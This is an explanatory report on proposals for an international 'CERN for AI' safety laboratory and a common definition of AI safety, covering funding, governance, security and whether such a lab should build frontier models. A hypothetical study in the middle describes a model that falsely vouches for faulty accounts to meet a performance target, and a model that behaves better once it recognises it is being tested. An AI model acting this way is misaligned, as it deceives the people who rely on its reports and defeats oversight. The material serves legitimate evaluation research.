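# International AI safety research projects and a common definition of AI safety

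## What do the two proposals ask for, and where do they come from?

An international AI safety research project is a proposed institution in which many governments would pool money, computing power and staff to work out how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Its advocates usually call it "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and still fund together. A second proposal, often raised in the same discussions, is that countries agree on what "AI safety" means, so that a test, law or research grant in one country covers roughly the same things as its counterpart in another. As of December 2026, the project is still a proposal, and governments continue to sign declarations about AI safety that don't define the term.

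Either proposal could go ahead without the other, since a laboratory's governing council can choose research topics without defining AI safety, and a shared definition doesn't require a laboratory. But the definition matters when a project with "AI safety" in its name decides which work to fund. A government concerned mainly with terrorists and hackers will choose differently from one concerned mainly with biased hiring software, or with machines escaping human control.

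### Basic terms

Both proposals are mainly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, uses the term similarly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power because the frontier moves as the technology does. A moving definition makes sense in science but is awkward in law, since a model that was at the frontier last year may be free to download this year.

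Most of a model consists of its weights, the numbers that the training process adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and nobody can then call them back. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. (The Consensus is a research agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026.)

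Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal points. Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, wrote in his Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) that training compute had grown by a factor of one hundred million over the previous ten years. University groups cannot match that growth on their own budgets, which is one reason advocates of a joint project look to governments.

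The project would do technical safety research, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes as developing measures against misuse and accidents that stem from the AI systems themselves. This research includes finding out what dangerous things a model can do, training it to behave better and working out safe ways to release it.

For example, a model with public weights may have absorbed details from its training text that are useful for making a biological weapon. The developer can train it to refuse questions about them, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. So researchers look for ways to remove the knowledge itself, which they call unlearning. They test these methods by retraining the altered model to see whether the knowledge comes back. If it returns after a little retraining, the method has failed. The Singapore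 Consensus lists durable unlearning, and tests for it, among its priorities. It rates careful filtering of the training data, so that the model never sees the dangerous material, as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

The last term, intergovernmental organisation, means a body such as CERN that its member states create by treaty or a similar agreement and then fund and govern jointly. A national agency does not qualify, even if it has many foreign partners, because one government can still close it or change its mission.

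### Why governments might pay together

The economic case rests on the idea of a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A lighthouse is the standard example. A published method for durable unlearning would be another, since every developer in every country could apply it without using it up.

Goods like this tend to attract too little money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a piece of research costs $20 million and would spare each of ten countries $5 million in harm. Together they would gain $50 million, so the research is worth doing. But a country that paid for it alone would spend $20 million to save $5 million, so each does better to wait for another to pay. If all ten wait, nobody does the research. A joint project in which each country contributes $2 million and avoids $5 million in harm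 solves most of the problem. Each member would still prefer to keep its $2 million and read the published results for free, so an informal promise to contribute may not hold. This is why advocates like the idea of a treaty with fixed shares.

Scientists from both China and the West have applied the phrase "global public good" to AI. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports a statement issued in Venice in 2024 by a group that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The group wanted states, companies and philanthropists to set up global funds for independent research on safety and on verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The funds would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The proposal did not include a central laboratory.

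The best-known early figures on whether safety research is short of money are Hogarth's. In 2021 the main companies trying to build human-level AI employed fewer than 100 people in total on alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems' goals match what people want. Alignment staff made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's headcount and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's, though 42 per cent at Anthropic, then a very young company. Hogarth also found other investors hard to persuade. These figures predate ChatGPT and the field has grown a good deal since, so they are more useful for understanding why people began to worry in 2023 than for describing the present. The list of unsolved problems in the Singapore Consensus is more durable evidence. Contributors to the Consensus think AI capabilities, use and revenues are all rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the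 risks.

The public-good argument has limits because safety is partly a private good. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose the customer, and Casper and colleagues call reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for work on these problems. They have much weaker reasons to pay for work that mostly benefits strangers, such as durable unlearning in a model that a company gives away, and a shared project would add most there. Casper and colleagues also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The developers lacked a sufficient incentive to use those methods, and a new laboratory would not have given them one.

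A separate argument is that risks cross borders. A state can regulate its own companies well and still be harmed when someone abroad misuses a model or an accident elsewhere spreads. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even for managing risks within a country's own territory. They add that states may hold back from regulating at all for fear of falling behind rivals. Public weights strengthen the argument about cross-border risk, because a single release reaches every country at once.

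Someone could accept the cross-border argument and still want an inspectorate instead of a laboratory like CERN. If the problem is that one country's laxity harms another, the direct remedy is common rules and a way to check compliance. Shared research helps indirectly, by giving regulators better tests and developers better safeguards.

### From "CERN for AI" to the appeals of 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, before the nickname was associated with safety. Marcus had medicine in mind, and argued that some problems are too complex for any single laboratory and of too little financial interest to companies such as Google and Facebook.

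*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), set out a detailed plan based on a recommendation that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had made in March 2021. It proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States, housed at a university, with its own laboratory and a programme of fellowships and conferences. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, would be the main sponsor. Allied governments would share funding and governance under a founding agreement that also covered the research agenda and rules on research security.

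The Stanford plan differed from most later proposals in two ways. It covered AI research in general, along with research on governance, without singling out safety. It was also meant for "like-minded" countries, and its stated aims included promoting democratic values and reinforcing American leadership, which in practice leaves out China. People have debated ever since whether a project can do its job without China, and whether it can do so with China.

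Safety became the central concern in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown the public how fast AI was advancing. In April, Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI, a neutral non-profit body that would look for both technical and political solutions. Hogarth's essay, published the same month, went much further. It imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build superhuman AI while the law forbade everyone else to try. Only provably safe systems could leave. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research and giving the work to an intergovernmental body. The comparison is loose, because particle physics never had much of a profit motive to remove, whereas the Island would have taken an existing business away from companies.

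In July Ho and colleagues named the narrower idea the AI Safety Project and discussed it alongside three other possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a body to set and perhaps enforce standards, and a partnership to spread access to AI. By the summer of 2023, people were comparing at least three different proposals to CERN: a general research institute for allies, a closed site with a monopoly on building the most powerful AI, and a laboratory that studies safety. Much confusion in later debates comes from treating these as one proposal.

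Ho and colleagues also saw the Stanford-style institute and a new British government taskforce on AI models as possible starting points for a multilateral effort, though both were still exploratory. Neither became one. The taskforce, which Hogarth went on to chair, became Britain's own safety institute, and the American plan was never carried out.

Governments meanwhile put their effort into summits, starting with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Only the first had "safety" in its title, and the Paris meeting was officially called the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit. The summits produced joint statements and, at Seoul, voluntary promises by companies about how they would handle severe risks, but none founded a shared laboratory. Several countries set up national safety institutes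 over the same period, and these have worked together in an International Network since November 2024.

The idea of a common definition has less history behind it. Part of it goes back to the commission that Ho and colleagues sketched, which they suggested might begin by writing a "conceptual framework" to give researchers a common language, as the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity had done. The need for a definition was already visible before the Bletchley summit, because "AI safety" was used for two different concerns. Marcus complained that the summit seemed to be mostly about future machines getting out of control, and he wanted equal attention for what criminals could do with the models of the day.

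The United Nations has since created something close to that commission. The General Assembly established an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue in August 2025, and the panel released a first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel assesses existing knowledge but does not run experiments.

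Political leaders then made two appeals in the autumn of 2026. The President of Finland's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Between the two, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The emphasis has changed since the calls of 2023, and the main requests are now for standards, outside testing and incident reports rather than a joint laboratory.

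### How things stand in December 2026

No government has announced that it is building a multinational laboratory for AI safety, and the closest official statements are tentative. The September appeal asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and creates no new agency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, still says that countries "could further explore" a UN-based platform. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a regional version of such a laboratory, which would build European models as well as study them.

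Governments do fund safety research, but through national channels. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada is putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. That is a large sum for one scientist's programme, and Canada decided on it without having to negotiate with any other government.

The nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration put "AI safety and security" in its title but did not define either term. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and saw value in classifying incidents the same way. In September, Bengio had similarly asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is a smaller request than a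 definition of AI safety, and probably an easier one to meet. Governments can agree that a model broke into a hospital's computers, and that they want such incidents reported, while still disagreeing about what a safe model would be.

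## How would an international AI safety research project work?

Ho and colleagues described the best-known outline, the AI Safety Project, in 2023. The project would be a laboratory with a large supply of compute, its own engineers and access to the leading companies' models. Experts from many countries would work there on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. The outline is short and leaves much undecided, including whether such a laboratory is the best way to do the work.

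### The AI Safety Project

Besides measuring models and training them to behave better, the staff would study how companies secure and monitor released systems and respond to accidents. A well-behaved model can still do harm if someone steals it, or if nobody notices when it fails.

Ho and colleagues think that bringing safety researchers together in one laboratory would have advantages over funding them where they are. They expect its prestige, computers and engineers to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else, and information to travel faster within a single community. Good leaders could also steer the effort towards the most important questions. These benefits are plausible, and the paper doesn't overstate them. One table matches the functions of international institutions to the goals they might serve. It lists only a "maybe" for whether safety research would help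 to make AI development and use safe, and a "no" for spreading the technology's benefits, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risks.

Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, Ho and colleagues thought the project would have to begin with those already worried about frontier models, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would broaden later, so that developers elsewhere would recognise the research and use it. The project would not have to be purely intergovernmental, as CERN and ITER (the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France) are, since much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits.

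Those two governments have since cooperated less smoothly than this plan assumed. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration blocked American models from going to Britain's AI Security Institute for early safety testing, and later lifted the block.

The project would have its own compute but would use AI developers' models under agreements with them. How much access it needs depends on the experiment. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, researchers only have to send it requests and read the answers, which they can do through an API, the connection that companies sell to software developers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a model work, requires access to those numbers, called weights, and to the design of the network. Ho and colleagues suggest that this kind of work may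 not need the latest models, which involve the most sensitive secrets.

For the rest, they propose structured access, which lets outsiders study a model in set ways without receiving a copy. The project could also keep sensitive information within small teams and have an internal review process. Whether companies would sign such agreements is probably the hardest practical question about the idea.

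Findings relevant to safety would be public, so every country could use them. Member states could jointly own other inventions with commercial value, or receive affordable licences to use them. This would give governments a reason to join and pay instead of waiting for free results. Ho and colleagues cite CERN's handling of its inventions as a precedent.

Many findings would have both safety and commercial value. For example, a training method that stops AI agents from deleting files is a safety finding that business customers would also pay for. Publishing the method would make membership less valuable, while licensing it would leave agents in non-member countries still deleting files. A publication policy would also need a category for findings the project should keep internal, such as a reliable way to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

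Ho and colleagues thought it "remains to be seen" whether the project would be the most effective approach, because models would be difficult to get and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, so they knew the companies' side of the problem well. They also noted that the laboratory could be combined with a commission that assesses the science. The obvious partner today would be the UN's scientific panel of 40 researchers. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) welcomed the panel's first assessment as a shared foundation for policy.

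### A laboratory with its own legal standing

Elliot Jones describes how such a project could be organised in more detail in an essay for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The essay appeared in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024). Jones describes CERN's main function as providing equipment that physicists could not otherwise afford. An AI counterpart would need data centres, fast networks and laboratories. It would also need people to deal with companies and governments, maintain funding and run channels for open research. Researchers from countries with little computing power could then take part. Because chips and servers can be added unit by unit, the facility could also expand much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects.

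The project's most distinctive job would be to broker access to models. Companies can test their own systems thoroughly, but they have little reason to open them to competitors, so no company is well placed to compare models across the industry. A neutral laboratory might persuade several companies to provide their models, training data and design documents, and could then compare the models for safety, bias and robustness (how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs). Leading companies had already promised some access to selected researchers, but Jones thought it unclear how much those promises would mean without legal requirements.

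The laboratory would turn this work into tools anyone could use, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. People still want such tools. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared the state of AI policy in July 2026 to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

Jones proposes a broader agenda than Ho and colleagues do. It includes research into an expanded definition of AI safety that would cover the full range of harms, with advice from a representative sample of humanity.

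CERN's founding convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which usually protect an organisation's premises and files from the host country's police and courts. Similar immunities would help an AI safety laboratory that held secrets from companies in several countries, because the host government could not simply demand to see them. Jones argues that CERN's status protects it from political pressure better than a national laboratory's does. Members can still apply pressure through the budget.

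The main argument for public funding concerns incentives. A company's safety team shares a budget with teams that bring in revenue, and the company loses money when a safety finding delays a product. A publicly funded laboratory has no product to delay, and it could also offer academics and students an alternative to a career in a big technology firm. Jones quotes Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, who hopes a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from all over the world.

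This argument is convincing about which topics a public laboratory could study, because such a laboratory could spend five years on a problem that no customer would pay to solve. The argument is less convincing about what the laboratory could find out, because companies would still own the most capable models, and a company that disliked a result could decline to renew its agreement with the laboratory. Jones recognises this dependence and warns that large firms might come to dominate the institution.

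An international project could not address some risks. For example, a model may pass every laboratory test and cause trouble only when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first. Jones concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible way to do certain parts of safety research, but could also turn out too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

### One study from proposal to publication

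The example below illustrates how such a laboratory could work. All its figures and rules are invented.

Suppose researchers in Nairobi and Toronto propose a shared test for deceptive behaviour, because each company uses its own and nobody can compare the results. The project's scientific committee likes the idea but asks for a better definition. A model that says something false may be mistaken, and a test that counts every mistake as a lie would not measure deception. The researchers settle on a narrower definition, under which a model behaves deceptively if it contradicts information in its working notes and does so more often when a false answer would help it reach its goal.

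The researchers build a simulated office in which the model keeps a company's accounts. In every trial, the model finds a large error and records it in its notes, and a simulated manager later asks whether the accounts are correct. In half the trials, nothing depends on the answer. In the other half, the model has a performance target that it will miss if it admits the error. Forgetfulness and confusion should affect both halves about equally, so they measure deception by the difference in how often the model says the accounts are correct.

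The project then negotiates API access with three companies. Each company has 30 days to read the draft paper and ask the researchers to remove trade secrets, but it cannot veto the results. A second team studies whether lying leaves a recognisable trace inside a model. That work requires access to the model's weights, so the team uses an older model whose developer has already published them.

The first company's model goes through 1,000 trials of each kind. It vouches for the faulty accounts in 20 trials (2 per cent) when nothing is at stake, and in 110 (11 per cent) when honesty would make it miss the target, a gap of 9 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.11 × 0.89/1000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1000), or about 1.1 points. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

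A more serious worry is that the model may have recognised that the office was a test and behaved better than it would in a real one. The researchers rerun the trials with more realistic records, and a group in a third country repeats the experiment using only the written instructions.

The project's reviewers now decide what to release. They publish the definition, the scoring software and the results for all three models. They hold back a third of the scenarios, because a developer could train its next model on them and raise its score without making the model more honest. National safety institutes receive the hidden scenarios under confidentiality rules and use them to test new models. The simulated office is also useful for testing ordinary accounting software, so member states get that version at a discount and everyone else pays full price, much as Ho and colleagues suggested for inventions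 with commercial value.

The published result does not establish how much deception is too much. Regulators and companies would have to choose a limit, and they might choose different ones. The study also depended on three companies agreeing to take part at the start. If the first company had expected a gap of 9 points, it might have refused, and the project could not have forced it to participate.

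### Other things called "CERN for AI"

The label now covers more than the three proposals that people compared to CERN in 2023. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found so many overlapping and competing descriptions that it sorted them into five concepts. (RAND is an American policy research organisation.)

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could use control over AI chips, sorts possible international AI projects by purpose. The most general kind would provide computers for any large AI research project. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public needs such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models itself, aiming to do so safely and share the benefits widely. The projects described by Ho and colleagues and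 by Jones are what the study calls a "CERN for AI Safety", which would work on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour.

The analogy with physics fits some of these better than others. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station exist because each needed equipment that no university, and in some cases no single country, could afford. Training a frontier model is similar, but the deception test in the example mainly requires the companies' cooperation. Some safety research is expensive, such as retraining a large model many times to see whether a safeguard survives. Even so, a safety laboratory would probably depend less on one enormous machine than CERN does, which weakens the argument for sharing costs.

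Governance is a problem for every version of the project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found no widespread agreement on how to run such an organisation or satisfy all the parties involved.

Politicians use the label even more loosely. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when announcing "gigafactories", very large data centres meant to speed up AI development in Europe. A Commission spokeswoman then said the reference was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

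The Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is at the other extreme. TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* presents it as a possible CERN for AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Like Hogarth's Island, MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, later used the phrase "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a plan to merge the leading development efforts into a single secure project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build advanced AI together, and cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

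RAND says people disagree about the form, function and purpose of a CERN for AI, so a common method can help show which of its five concepts might deliver the greatest value and what obstacles each would face. It proposes Porter's five forces, a tool that the business scholar Michael Porter devised to judge the competitive pressure on an industry. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new competitors, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. Fortune's *How the OpenAI vs Google battle looks* (2025) applied them to the AI industry and rated rivalry as strong and intensifying, and the threat of substitutes, such as the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, as medium and growing.

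A rough example, which is not part of RAND's analysis, shows how the tool might help. A safety laboratory's suppliers would be very powerful, because a few companies hold the models it has to study. National safety institutes and the companies' own safety teams would be substitutes for it. If the laboratory trained its own frontier models, it would depend less on those companies for access, but it would compete with them directly for chips and engineers.

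The tool needs some care when applied to a public body, though, because Porter designed it for firms, and a good substitute hurts a firm. If national institutes can already produce a trustworthy test for deception, the public is better off, and member governments can spend their money on research the institutes cannot do.

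## Should the project build advanced AI as well as study it?

The laboratory that Ho and colleagues propose would study models that companies had already built. Under several other proposals, the laboratory would train frontier models itself. Doing so would multiply the cost, attract spies, and make the laboratory a rival of the companies whose models it might otherwise borrow. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they doubt that anyone can make advanced AI safe by examining finished models from outside.

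### Why build at all?

One reason to build advanced AI is to discover dangerous behaviour early. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* asks the US government to build models far more powerful than companies can yet justify commercially, including some that may be dangerous. Researchers would test these models to their limits and watch for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking, years before it appeared in a product. The proposal is for one country, but the argument applies equally well to an international project. It only holds if the laboratory is ahead of the companies, because testing older models would reveal only what the companies' customers already knew.

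Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, worry that a model's abilities may improve quickly during training, so a test at the end could come too late. Outsiders also cannot stop someone else's training run.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, adds that the leading companies mostly copy one another's strategies. If nobody can make their shared approach safe, outside testing will only confirm the problem. The think tank would therefore try designs that companies neglect. Some combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, some come with a mathematical proof that the system will stay within set limits, and some imitate human reasoning so that people can predict what the system will do.

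This argument about neglected designs is the strongest objection to a study-only laboratory. Such a laboratory can download open models, but most are built in the same basic way as the closed ones. But testing a new design doesn't require frontier-scale computing at first, since researchers could try it on small models and ask for more compute if it worked. So the case for training some models is much stronger than the case for competing at the frontier.

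The main argument against building advanced AI is that the project would become another competitor. The Centre for Future Generations itself describes AI development as a race in which companies cut corners on safety, and a well-funded public entrant would give each of them another reason to hurry. The project would also lose much of its value as a neutral broker, the role Chatham House had in mind for a CERN for AI, because companies are unlikely to share their training data and design documents with an organisation that trains rival models.

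Building can also spread dangerous technology, even when the builder has good intentions. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from their own plan. Their researchers might learn to get the same performance from a smaller, less opaque model, which would help safety. But if the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

The four designs below deal with the competitor problem differently. The European plan accepts one more builder, while Miles Brundage would merge the existing ones. MAGIC would outlaw all other builders, and the joint laboratory proposed in 2025 focuses on containing the most dangerous work.

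### A European builder

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations published its plan for a laboratory meant to solve the scientific problem of trustworthy AI and give Europe its own frontier models. The think tank fears that European users could otherwise face price rises from American suppliers or lose access to those suppliers' models.

To compete with the leading companies by 2026, the laboratory would have needed about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on no more than five campuses. At €65,000 each, the chips come to €13 billion. The connections between them add €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment another €6.5 billion. A staff of 3,000, at an average cost of €500,000 a year each, takes €4.5 billion over three years. Energy and other running costs bring the total to €31.5 billion, which the report presents as a range of €30–35 billion. (The energy line looks too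 high. The report's own assumptions about price and load give roughly €0.9 billion, while its chart shows €1.5 billion. Next to the price of the chips this hardly matters.)

Europe has not built these campuses, so a laboratory that started today would need a new estimate. It would also need money after the third year, because AI chips last about four years on average.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to run the laboratory. The model is ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives talented programme directors money, a deadline and unusual freedom to hire and spend. In the European version, a candidate for programme director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of outside experts. If the leadership approved the plan, the programme would run for five to seven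 years, either through partner institutions across Europe or, for sensitive work, with a team inside the laboratory.

Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals, provided that those had a large enough effect. They would reserve at least 25 per cent of compute and staff spending for foundational research, because they expect money to shift towards quick applications otherwise. A laboratory that kept to this minimum could spend the other three quarters on scaling up models, applying them and designing hardware, so it would be only partly a safety laboratory.

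Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the governing board. The weight of their votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would require a supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve large model releases but stay out of daily management. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and release. Companies could advise and contribute money but would not control the laboratory.

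The founding members would be EU countries and their close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work.

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer that the new laboratory take the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, an EU structure for research partnerships between public bodies and companies. A treaty organisation like CERN takes years to set up, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC has struggled to hire staff, and the EU's auditors counted 36 in their report for 2023, after a year of missed recruitment targets. Petropoulos and colleagues trace EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance, and want the new laboratory's rules to state who is responsible for hiring. They would also avoid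 the restrictive hiring conditions that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily.

The laboratory's security would have two tiers, based on a five-level scale from RAND. Open research would have level 1 or 2 protection, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The most capable models would have level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's best hacking organisations. Level 5, meant to stop those organisations' top-priority operations, could come later.

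The laboratory would also become more cautious about releasing its models as they grew more capable. It would publish the weights of the safer models and license the weights of riskier ones to trusted companies. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights to itself and sell only the use of the model. Licensing is a weak point, because a licensed copy is only as secure as the company that holds it.

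Reddel and Pataki respond to the worry about adding a competitor in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, arguing that the laboratory would avoid the companies' dangerous competitive dynamics because its purpose would be to create value for society, not for shareholders. But they also propose a shareholder system that pays members dividends from commercialised models. Finance ministers who had put in billions would probably want those dividends, and delaying a release would postpone them. The laboratory might still be more patient than a company, but it would face some of the same pressure.

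### Would it always be behind?

A public laboratory that starts years after the AI companies may never catch up with them. If it doesn't, it will have spent tens of billions of euros on models that few people use, and it will not see dangerous capabilities before the companies do.

The Centre for Future Generations agrees that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at their own method, because those companies have more experience, years of confidential improvements and better infrastructure. It mainly argues that betting on several neglected designs would give Europe a chance to change the method. It also argues that a big investment is financially safer than a small one, since the market rewards the best models and a cheap second-rate one might earn almost nothing. If the whole effort failed, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and academics.

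By 2025 supporters could also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had produced competitive models with relatively modest resources. Petropoulos and colleagues took this as evidence that the richest developer would not necessarily win, because progress had come to depend more on work done after a model's initial training. They wrote this in a year when Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure.

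The replies are hard to reconcile. If clever methods can make up for a shortage of chips, the argument for buying 200,000 of them is weaker. Supporters could reasonably answer that a laboratory needs tens of billions to compete at all, even if the largest budget doesn't decide who wins. But Europe would still be spending that much on an uncertain chance of success. Renting out the chips as a fallback would recover some of the money but do nothing for safety.

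Reddel and Pataki also think a public laboratory could overtake the companies in safety research, since companies put far more effort into capabilities. This is the most convincing reply, but it is also a good argument for a laboratory that does safety research and leaves frontier training to others.

Some supporters prefer a comparison with Airbus. Public AI (2025) presents a plan for an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and European states would run together with companies. It points out that Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. Airbus shows that governments can help to create a company that catches up with the market leader. But Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing in a year until 2003, and few people working on AI safety expect to have 33 years to catch up.

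### What the European Commission has done with the name

In her 2024 political guidelines, Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. The Commission has since split the idea between two schemes.

The Commission planned a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories that von der Leyen announced in February 2025, close to the roughly €25 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wanted to spend on data centres. The gigafactories would be far bigger than the EU's earlier "AI factories". Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that the spending cap for one AI factory would buy only about 5,000 GB200 superchips. But a gigafactory supplies computing power to developers and researchers without the research programmes, expert boards and safety mission that the Centre proposed.

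The research council has survived in a smaller form as RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025, with roughly €100 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE is a virtual institute that connects existing teams, and much of its purpose is to help scientists in other fields use AI. Its aims also include basic research on safe frontier models, so in 2026 safety is one of several research topics under the "CERN for AI" label. The EU has no central laboratory that trains frontier models to make them safe.

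### Merging the builders

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes bringing existing competitors together in one project to avoid adding another. A small group of companies and countries would start the project and admit others over time. It would eventually become the world's leading developer of advanced AI, for civilian purposes only.

Brundage's argument is partly about fairness. Superhuman AI would expose everyone to risk, so everyone should share in its benefits, and the people who build it should answer to more than one company's shareholders or one country's voters. There are also two practical reasons. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher may now work for different companies, so no project has both. And a project with a large lead could stop when it found a safety problem and still be ahead, whereas a company with a rival close behind risks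 losing its lead whenever it stops.

The order of the work matters most in this plan. Members would first develop secure chips and data centres together, aiming for level 5 on RAND's security scale. Next they would do joint safety research and agree on how to scale up safely. After that, they would pool their knowledge to build AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute smaller versions of it around the world. Brundage expects the steps to overlap, with pilot projects along the way. But he thinks it would be a mistake to begin by combining everyone's computing power and technical secrets, because someone could steal the resulting model before anyone knew how to control it.

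The European plan begins with weaker protection and improves it later. Brundage would begin with strong protection, which is safer, but that first step would be slow. According to Brundage, today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure, and the best security features in chips do not yet work for models of commercial size.

Members could begin with a shared site where the government supplies power and guards while each company keeps its own chips. This would save money without yet requiring the companies to trust one another with their methods. Later, the project might divide technical secrets among its teams so that a single defector could not take everything to a rival. Government hackers, perhaps from America's National Security Agency, would regularly test security by trying to break in. The project would also give whistleblowers strong protection, so that leaders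 could not lie for long about who controlled the models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, with its computers on American soil and protected by the national security services. It warns that these conditions would probably make it much harder to recruit and keep staff, and would slow the research. A merged project could accept the delay if it had no close rivals, but if an important company or country stayed outside, the delay would help that outsider.

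Brundage's plan has no fixed membership, budget or voting rules, and he says the idea has a low "policy readiness level". He is unsure whether a government agency, a non-profit or a group of existing companies should run it. The choice of members would greatly change the project. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want a lab that includes the two biggest rivals, the United States and China.

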